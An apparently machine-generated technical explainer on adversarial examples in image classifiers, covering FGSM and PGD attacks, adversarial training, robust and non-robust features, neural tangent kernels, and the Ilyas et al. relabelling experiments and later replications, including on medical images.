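# Non-robust features in standard training and how kernel methods identify them

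## Background: adversarial examples, features and kernels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that an otherwise accurate classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, which use photographs, a neural network that correctly labels a picture of a car labels it an aeroplane after an attacker shifts every pixel by an amount too small to see. Nearly every image classifier trained in the ordinary way has this weakness, and researchers still do not agree on its cause.

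One account attributes adversarial examples to the data. Images contain many patterns that correlate with the label, and some are so faint that a tiny change to the image reverses them. People overlook these patterns, called non-robust features, but a network trained for accuracy learns to use them, and an attacker can then reverse them. This account is hard to check directly because nobody can simply read off which patterns a network with millions of weights relies on. Kernel methods, an older and mathematically simpler family of models, can help because a very wide neural network behaves just like one under certain conditions. A kernel method's prediction splits into separate functions, and researchers can measure how accurate and how fragile each one is.

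### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image $x$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that made a network $f$ output a chosen wrong label $l$, minimising $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$ and keeping every pixel in its valid range. They found such a change for every image they tried. The classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, whereas adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Many of the perturbed images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers and ones trained on a separate half of the data. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for this transfer between models.

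Later work mostly fixes the size of the change in advance. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, usually the most that any one pixel may move, which in symbols is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ for a perturbation $\delta$. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, typical budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Those are the values that Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, give in their lecture notes. Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy when an attacker may perturb each input within the budget:

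$$\text{clean} = \Pr\big[C(x)=y\big], \qquad \text{robust} = \Pr\big[C(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\big].$$

Nobody can check every perturbation $\delta$ for a large network. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Training works by lowering a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when a model with weights $\theta$ does badly on input $x$ with label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel, which direction makes things worse. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

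$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

For a linear classifier, FGSM gives exactly the worst perturbation within its budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

A deep network is not linear, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and uses a projection $\Pi$ to pull the image back whenever it leaves the budget:

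$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better. The experiment supports this conclusion but doesn't rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss that gradient-based attacks could miss.

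Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Standard training picks weights that minimise the average loss on unaltered data; adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

and in practice it alternates between perturbing a batch of images against the current network and updating the weights on the perturbed batch. It works, up to a point. The best networks of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. It also has a price in clean accuracy. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report a standard CIFAR-10 network with 95.3% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and an adversarially trained one with 90.8% and 70.9%.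 (Their budget there limits the total Euclidean length of the perturbation, to 0.5, instead of the movement of each pixel.)

Before 2019, adversarial examples were usually explained by networks being too close to linear, inputs having too many dimensions, or training sets being too small. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linear explanation. If a linear score has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $a$, changing each input by at most $\epsilon$ can shift the score by up to $\epsilon a n$, so the largest possible shift grows with the number of pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, measured how often a network switches from one linear piece to another along a line through an image. It found more switches in the direction of the one-step FGSM attack than in random directions. An image and its adversarial neighbour therefore do not lie on the same linear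 piece, although the literal version of the explanation requires them to. Networks may still be approximately linear, because one-step attacks would hardly succeed so often if the gradient at the original image were uninformative.

Ilyas and colleagues also object to the other two. Theorems about high dimension show that no classifier can be robust for certain data, but adversarial training produces fairly robust classifiers on standard image sets. The argument from scarce data rests on a model by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the dimension. Ilyas and colleagues accept that result and think their own view implies something like it. But they argue that scarcity does not explain why a network can learn to classify ordinary images from images whose labels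 match only their perturbations.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Here, a feature is any function $f$ from inputs to numbers that a classifier can use to predict the label. This is much wider than the everyday sense, in which a feature of a picture is something like a tail or a wheel. Labels $y$ are either $+1$ or $-1$. Two versions of the remaining definitions are in use, and they do not always agree.

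Ilyas and colleagues define everything by correlation with the label. They first shift and scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one, so that nobody can make a feature look better by multiplying it by a hundred. A feature is then $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho,$$

and it is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

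$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$, which means an attacker can flip its correlation with the label. In this framework, a classifier is the sign of a weighted sum of features, and standard training lowers a loss that falls as this sum becomes more correlated with the label. The loss depends on $\rho$ but not on $\gamma$, so standard training does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

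Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use accuracy instead, partly because accuracy carries over easily to problems with more than two classes. They treat the sign of the feature as a prediction and define

$$\rho=\Pr\big[\mathrm{sign} f(x)=y\big],\qquad \gamma=\Pr\big[\mathrm{sign} f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every allowed } \delta\big].$$

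A feature is useful if $\rho$ is higher than the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. A useful feature is non-robust if $\gamma$ is zero or very close to zero, and robust if $\gamma$ is clearly above zero. This threshold for robustness is low. Suppose a feature only outputs $+1$ or $-1$ and is right on 30% of inputs under attack. With two balanced classes, that is worse than random guessing, but the accuracy version still counts the feature as robust because 30% is clearly above zero. The correlation version does not, because the feature's correlation under attack is $0.3-0.7=-0.4$.

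Neither version captures the intuitive idea perfectly. Ilyas and colleagues concede Gabriel Goh's point that their definition also admits features made by adding a useless, fragile signal to a useful, robust one. The sum counts as useful and non-robust even though its fragile part predicts nothing. They hold that their experiments nonetheless rule out this possibility.

For example, suppose each label is 1 or $-1$, each input consists of two numbers, A and B, and an attacker can change each number by up to 0.1. A equals the label with probability 0.9 and the opposite of the label otherwise. B is 0.05 times the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02. Without an attack, B's sign matches the label 99.4% of the time, because its mean is 2.5 standard deviations from zero. An attacker can move B by 0.1 against the label, which changes its mean to $-0.05$ times the label, and its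 sign then matches the label only 0.6% of the time. The same change never flips A's sign, because A always has size 1 and the attacker can reduce that only to 0.9.

| Predictor | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with label | Correlation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.93 | −0.93 |
| Best combination of A and B | 99.7% | 1.6% | 0.94 | −0.72 |

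Under both versions of the definitions, A is robust and B is non-robust. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses B if it can use only one of the two, and using both makes it hardly more accurate under attack. The most accurate rule is the sign of $2.2A+250B$, where each weight comes from the odds of a label given that number. The B term typically has size 12.5 and the A term has size 2.2, so A determines the sign only when B is very near zero.

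This example is a simplified version of one that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues analysed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Their inputs have one strong coordinate, like A, and a large number $d$ of weak ones, each a small multiple of the label plus noise of standard deviation 1. With 2,500 weak coordinates of strength 0.05, each one alone predicts the label 52% of the time, and their average is exactly B. Changing a single weak coordinate slightly has little effect, but an attacker can shift all of them slightly in the same direction. The small changes add up, as in the linear explanation, but here the weights are correct for the task and more data would not change them.

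Tsipras and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every classifier. If the strong coordinate is right with probability $p$ and the attack budget is at least twice the strength of the weak coordinates, a classifier with clean error $e$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$. The proof considers inputs where A and B disagree. In clean data, most of these are inputs where A is wrong, which happens 10% of the time. After an attack on B, most are inputs where A is right, which happens 90% of the time. The inputs look identical in the two situations, so a classifier that follows A when they disagree gains at most nine points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 9% robust accuracy in this example, and at most 19% with the value $p=0.95$ that Tsipras and colleagues use. They also show that,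 for linear classifiers in their model, adversarial training ends up relying on the strong coordinate alone. In this example, that corresponds to using only A, which gives 90% accuracy with or without an attack.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to data constructed so that accuracy and robustness conflict. They do not claim that photographs must have this conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training still finds a fragile one.

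### Kernel machines

A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs. A kernel function $K(x,x')$ gives the similarity of two inputs as a number, and the prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the $n$ training points:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

A function of two inputs is a kernel only if it equals the inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ for some numerical description $\phi$ of each input, which may be very long or even infinite. A kernel machine is therefore a linear model applied to $\phi(x)$, but it can be strongly non-linear in $x$ itself.

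The Gram matrix $K(X,X)$ is the $n\times n$ table of kernel values between all pairs of training points. Kernel regression chooses the weights $c_i$ so that the predictions on the training points match the labels. Stacked into vectors, the requirement reads $K(X,X)\,c=Y$, and when the Gram matrix is invertible the answer is $c=K(X,X)^{-1}Y$. With $K(x,X)$ as the list of similarities between a new input and the training points, the prediction is

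$$f(x)=K(x,X)^\top K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y.$$

For example, two training points might have labels $+1$ and $-1$, with similarity 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other. Solving the two equations gives weights $2$ and $-2$. A new input with similarity 0.8 to the positive point and 0.4 to the negative one gets the prediction $2(0.8)-2(0.4)=0.8$, so the classifier outputs $+1$. The weights are larger in magnitude than the labels because the two points are similar, and fitting both labels requires amplifying the difference between them.

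This procedure reproduces every training label exactly, including wrong ones. This is called interpolation. A common variant, ridge regression, adds a penalty on large weights and so leaves some error on the training set. The formula above is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty shrinks to zero.

### From a neural network to a kernel

A neural network $f(x;\theta)$ depends on its weights $\theta$ in a complicated way. Near the starting weights $\theta_0$, though, one can replace it with its first-order approximation:

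$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights and can still be as non-linear in $x$ as the original network. It is a linear model in which the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ serves as the description $\phi(x)$. The matching kernel is the neural tangent kernel, NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced:

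$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

Two inputs are similar in this sense if adjusting the weights slightly in the same way changes the outputs on both. For a linear model $f(x)=w^\top x$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the kernel is the inner product $x^\top x'$.

The kernel appears without any approximation once one follows the output of a network during training. Let the learning rate $\eta$ be small enough for gradient descent to trace a smooth path, and let the loss be half the squared error. The weights move along $-\eta\sum_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\,(f(x_i)-y_i)$. By the chain rule, the output on any input $x$ changes at the rate

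$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

Each training error changes the output at $x$ in proportion to the similarity between $x$ and that training point. The equation holds for any network, with $\Theta_t$, the empirical NTK, computed from the weights at time $t$. Because $\Theta_t$ changes as the weights change, one generally cannot solve the equation by hand.

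Great width removes the difficulty. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units shows why. Write it as $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ is the non-linear function that each unit applies and all the weights start as independent random draws. Its tangent kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Big[\sigma(w_j^\top x)\,\sigma(w_j^\top x')+a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x)\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x')\;x^\top x'\Big],$$

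an average over units. By the law of large numbers the average settles, as $m$ grows, on a value that no longer depends on the particular draw. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) separates this result from a more surprising one, that in the same limit the kernel also stays constant throughout training. Jacot and colleagues proved both for fully connected networks of any depth. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the non-linear function and the variance of the initial weights. Each hidden unit changes less and less as the width grows, but there are so many units that their combined effect still fits the data.

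Cagnetta and colleagues show that the Gram matrix changes by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt m$ over the whole of training, so making the network a hundred times wider makes the bound ten times tighter. They assume distinct training points, an invertible Gram matrix, a smooth and bounded non-linear function, and a learning rate below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. The theorem also needs the factor $1/\sqrt m$ written into the network itself, as above. This factor changes the gradients but not the set of functions the network can represent. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey that shares its main title with the paper by Jacot and colleagues, points out that under the scaling most practitioners use, the kernel at initialisation grows without limit as the network widens.

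Training is in the lazy regime when the tangent kernel stays almost fixed. Networks of ordinary width trained at ordinary learning rates leave this regime, so results for a fixed kernel need a separate check before being applied to them.

With $\Theta$ fixed, the equation for the outputs on the training set becomes linear:

$$\frac{d f_t(X)}{dt}=-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,\big(f_t(X)-Y\big).$$

If the network starts with output zero everywhere, the solution is $f_t(X)=\big(I-e^{-\eta\Theta(X,X)t}\big)Y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The remaining error is therefore $e^{-\eta\Theta(X,X)t}\,Y$. Putting that error into the equation for a new input and integrating over time gives the closed-form prediction

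$$f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)^\top\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(I-e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\,Y.$$

As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes and the formula becomes kernel regression with the NTK. Everything on the right-hand side is known before training starts, because the architecture fixes $\Theta$ and the data supply $X$ and $Y$. The assumption of zero initial output is mild, since one can train the difference of two identical copies of a network, which starts at zero. Without this change, the formula gives the average prediction over random initialisations, and each individual network adds a random term that vanishes on the training points once training has converged.

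### The order in which a network learns

The matrix exponential in the formula hides a simple schedule, and the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix bring it out. An eigenvector $v$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per training point, that the matrix only stretches: $\Theta(X,X)\,v=\lambda v$, where the factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The $n$ eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other, and any set of labels is a sum of components along them. In those terms the training error at time $t$ is

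$$Y-f_t(X)=\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,(v_i^\top Y)\,v_i.$$

The error along each $v_i$ decays independently and exponentially at the rate $\eta\lambda_i$, so the network learns the components with large eigenvalues first.

The Gram matrix of the two-point example, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, has two eigenvectors. One gives both points the same value and has eigenvalue 1.5. The other gives them opposite values and has eigenvalue 0.5. If that matrix came from an NTK, the network would learn what the two similar points have in common three times as fast as the difference between them. At $\eta t=2$, it would still have 5% of the shared component and 37% of the difference left to learn.

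Larger data sets behave in the same way. Components with large eigenvalues tend to vary slowly, with similar values on similar inputs, and components with small eigenvalues change sharply between inputs that the kernel treats as nearly alike. Cagnetta and colleagues call the resulting tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones spectral bias. Jacot and colleagues saw in it a reason for stopping training early, since the components with small eigenvalues are typically the noisier ones. For a new input the same expansion reads

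$$f_t(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \big(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\big)\,\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\big(\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i\big)\,\big(v_i^\top Y\big),$$

and each term is a function from inputs to numbers, so it is a feature by the definitions above and has a usefulness and a robustness of its own.

Jacot and colleagues tested whether real networks learn a component of the tangent kernel at the rate set by its eigenvalue. Using 512 MNIST digits, they computed the leading components for a network with 10,000 units per layer. The largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and belonged to a nearly constant function; the next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from their initial output only along the second component. In the infinite-width theory, the output should move to that target in a straight line at the exponential rate set by the second eigenvalue.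 Wider networks matched this behavior more closely. The narrow networks deviated from the line and, unexpectedly, reached the target sooner, probably because their kernels grew during training. Multiplying the kernel by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that factor, and in a separate test with a four-layer network, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 steps at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000.

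## Training on images whose labels match only their perturbations

The first evidence that ordinary classifiers use non-robust features came from experiments on deep networks that did not involve kernel methods. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on altered images and tested them on ordinary photographs. They built one training set to contain mainly robust features, and two others in which only non-robust features would predict the label correctly.

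The experiments used CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5, and Restricted ImageNet, with a limit of 3. Restricted ImageNet has larger images than CIFAR-10 and groups related ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

### Removing non-robust features from the training set

The last step of a deep network is a linear classifier applied to the activations of its last hidden layer. Those activations are therefore the features that the network uses, in the sense defined above. In an adversarially trained network they should be mostly robust. Let $g(x)$ be the last-layer activations of such a network. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

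1. They picked another training image at random, whatever its label.
2. Starting from that image, they changed the pixels by gradient descent to make $\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$ as small as possible, where $x_r$ is the changed image. For CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps.
3. They stored $x_r$ with the label $y$.

Suppose $x$ shows a frog and the starting image shows a truck. Gradient descent produces an image with nearly the same activations as the frog, and this image is labeled "frog". Patterns from the truck image that $g$ does not respond to may remain, but they cannot help predict the label because the starting image was chosen at random. The method assumes that gradient descent does not change these patterns, which nobody can check for every pattern.

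Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this "robustified" set in the standard way and attacked it on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
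| Standard, images matched to a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The control in the last row repeats the procedure with the activations of a standard network. The network trained on those images was accurate but had almost no robustness, so the matching procedure does not produce robustness by itself. Both results held when the new network's architecture differed from that of the network supplying the activations, which means the images do not simply encode the old network's weights. Attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps lowered the robust accuracy at budget 0.25 by at most two points.

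*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a set of replies to comments on the original work, concludes that no ingredient of standard training, such as the optimiser or the architecture, can be enough to cause vulnerability on every data set, because a network trained on the robustified set with all the usual ingredients came out partly robust.

The network trained on robustified images was still much less robust than the adversarially trained network. At budget 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77% on its own training images, 62% on new robustified images and 48% on ordinary test images. About half of the drop therefore comes from failing to generalise to new robustified images, and the other half from the difference between robustified and ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and also tested an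 attack that can change each pixel by up to 8/255. Under that attack, an adversarially trained network had 61.6% accuracy and a network trained on robustified images had 2.0%. This budget allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. Training on robustified images can make a standard network harder to attack, but it does not replace adversarial training.

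### Relabelling perturbed images

For the other two training sets, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$ for each training image and ran 100 steps of PGD to find a nearly identical image that a standard network assigned to $t$. They labelled this perturbed image $t$. The resulting set looks mislabelled to a person, since a photograph of a dog may be labelled "frog". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

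In the random-target set, $t$ is drawn at random from all the classes, so the visible content of an image gives no information about its label. In the fixed-target set, $t$ is always the next class in the list, so every CIFAR-10 dog is labelled "frog" and every frog "horse".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
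| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The new networks did much better, so the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the labels of ordinary images. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, such as a strong response to a pattern unrelated to the classes of real photographs, a new network could learn that pattern and fit its training labels, but it would do no better than guessing on ordinary photographs. The networks also reached 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result does not depend on one much-used set of test images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* confirmed that networks learn from both relabelled sets.

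The fixed-target set is the harder test because the visible content predicts the wrong label. A network can fit the training labels perfectly by learning to label dog shapes "frog", but it would then misclassify almost every ordinary image. It does well on ordinary images only if it relies more on the patterns in the perturbations than on the visible content.

The example with the numbers A and B from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose we move each input's B by 0.1 against its label and then reverse the label. B now has the same distribution as in genuine inputs with the new label, but A agrees with the new label only 10% of the time. The most accurate rule for this training set is the sign of $250B-2.2A$. This rule gives A the wrong sign for unaltered data, but it is still right on 98.2% of that data because B has far more influence on the result. A rule learned from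 A alone would be right only 10% of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether their CIFAR-10 network had learned from the perturbations or from the images' visible content. They compared its predictions on test images with the original labels and with labels shifted by one class, which a network relying on visible content would predict. It matched the original label on 43.7% of the images and the shifted label on 16.2%. When they computed the perturbations from an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Perturbations of that size seldom change a robust network's prediction, so they add little that could predict the new label, and the new network learned to predict the shifted label from visible content, such as "frog" for a dog.

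The 43.7% does not measure how much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from non-robust features. The attack can change each image only within a fixed budget, so it may leave out some useful patterns of the target class. Training on this set also teaches the network to associate visible content with the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues had no good way to decide when to stop training, since images held out from the relabelled set are mislabelled in the same way, so they reported the accuracy at the end of training instead of the best accuracy reached during it.

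### Robust features that leak into the perturbations

Small changes to robust features could also explain the random-target result. Suppose a robust feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. An attack that aims for "cat" raises the feature slightly, perhaps from $-1$ to $-0.9$ on a picture of a dog, and an attack that aims for "dog" lowers it. Because the targets are random, the feature has no correlation with the new labels before the attack. Afterwards it has a small correlation in the correct direction, and a network could learn from that without using any non-robust feature.

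Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. Goh trained a robust linear classifier and used its ten outputs, one per class, as features. Because these features are linear, one can prove that they are robust to perturbations of Euclidean length 0.25. Goh then trained another linear classifier on each relabelled set, using only these ten features. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% after training on random targets and 6.8% after training on fixed targets.

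Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for Restricted ImageNet. The matching CIFAR-10 network reached 63.3%, which is 53.3 points better than guessing. The ten features recover 13.5 of those points, or about a quarter. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since non-linear robust features could leak more. A control by Ilyas and colleagues also suggests leakage. They built a random-target set from an adversarially trained network, which has mostly robust features to perturb, and a new network trained on that set still reached 25.2%.

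Engstrom and colleagues agree that leakage happens, and say it was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target set. In that set, a robust feature starts out correlated with the original class, and by definition no perturbation within the budget can reverse that correlation. Leakage can weaken the misleading correlation a little, but a network that relied on robust features would still do badly on ordinary images. The 6.8% accuracy in Goh's test, which is worse than guessing, fits this argument, and Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target accuracy. The random-target figures, including the 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, are less reliable evidence because an unknown part of each may come from leakage.

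Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network is in effect a copy of the old one, since the old network chose every perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works between different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. They accepted that it copies features, but copied features would help it classify new photographs only if they predicted those photographs' labels.

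### Why attacks transfer between networks

If different networks trained on similar photographs learn similar non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation of why attacks transfer between networks, using a fixed-target set built from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. They trained five architectures on the set and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained the same architectures on the original data and measured how often attacks computed on the ResNet-50 fooled them.

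The attacks more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the relabelled images. The same pattern appeared when Ilyas and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced the intended wrong class. The comparison covers only five architectures, and some other property of an architecture could affect both measurements. Still, the explanation predicted this link, which need not have existed. Preetum Nakkiran also built adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and networks learn nothing useful from them, which fits the same trend.

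Engstrom and colleagues do not claim that the data alone cause adversarial examples. A useful non-robust feature may exist in the images but be learnable only by certain architectures. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that such features are useful only when networks train on labels.

### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The sets include tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT slices and ultrasound. They reduced every image to 32 by 32 pixels, let each pixel change by up to 4/255, and kept only images that the first network classified correctly. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, because some classes are much larger than others.

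Networks trained on the relabelled images beat guessing on all five datasets. They reached 59.2% on the tissue slides of PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so robust features may have leaked into these perturbations too, and their conclusion that the networks exploit non-robust features alone is too strong. Repeating the experiment with fixed targets would show how much of the accuracy remains without this leakage.

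Their comparison with adversarial training does not have this problem. On PathMNIST, a standard network reached 88.6% balanced accuracy and an adversarially trained one reached 76.1%. On OctMNIST, a dataset of retinal scans, the figures were 82.9% and 72.6%. Under a strong combination of attacks, the standard networks' accuracy fell to almost zero on all five datasets, while the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%.

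The order changed when Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or altered them in other artificial ways. The standard network then scored 24.9% on PathMNIST and 27.7% on OctMNIST, against 45.8% and 60.9% for the adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training gave the best result on altered images in every set except PneumoniaMNIST. Features that help on images from the same source can therefore hurt accuracy when image quality changes, even without an attacker. Mouton and colleagues did not train any network on the blurred or noisy images, which might have narrowed the gap, or test images from other hospitals.

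### Two Gaussian classes

These experiments do not explain what makes a useful feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues worked out a case in which one can calculate it. The labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally likely, and the inputs of each class form a Gaussian cloud:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_*,\ \Sigma_*).$$

The learner estimates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood and classifies an input $x$ by the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The covariance defines the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the length of a change $\delta$ in standard deviations, as $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$. Moving an input by 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but a full standard deviation where it is 0.1. The attacker's budget uses Euclidean length, which treats all directions alike.

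In the theorem, the attacker raises the learner's loss as far as possible while paying for the size of the perturbation at a rate $C$. If $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the variances of the data along the $d$ principal directions, and $C$ is larger than $1/\sigma_i$ for each of them, the average loss rises by

$$\operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d=\sum_{i=1}^d\Big(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i-1}\Big)^2-d.$$

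For a fixed total variance, the rise is smallest when all the variances are equal, so that the data's distance and the attacker's distance agree up to a constant. With two directions and $C=4$, variances of 1 and 1 give a rise of 1.6, while variances of 1.7 and 0.3 give a rise of 35.4, almost all of it from the direction with variance 0.3.

Ilyas and colleagues equate this mismatch between the two distances with the existence of non-robust features. The formula supports this only in part, because it does not contain the mean $\mu_*$, so a narrow direction raises the loss by the same amount whether or not the two classes differ along it. In addition, the loss measures how well the Gaussian model fits the inputs rather than counting classification errors. A narrow direction is a useful non-robust feature only if the class means differ along it.

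A second theorem gives the effect of adversarial training. The learner still finds the correct mean, but its covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is very large for a tiny budget and shrinks as the budget grows. With a tiny budget, $\Sigma_r$ is almost equal to the true covariance. As the budget grows, the identity matrix $I$ contributes more, and the learner behaves as if the narrow directions were noisier than they are. The theorem holds for budgets below some limit and for a slightly simplified attacker, and the simplification becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.

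For example, suppose the data have variance 1 along a wide direction, with class means at $\pm1$, and variance 0.01 along a narrow direction, with class means at $\pm0.2$. The narrow direction is the better predictor because its class means are two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the wide direction. With $1/\lambda=0.1$, adversarial training raises the learned variances to 1.19 along the wide direction and 0.137 along the narrow one.

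| Training | Weight on wide direction | Weight on narrow direction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack of length 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 20 | 98.7% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.84 | 1.46 | 90.8% | 76.9% |

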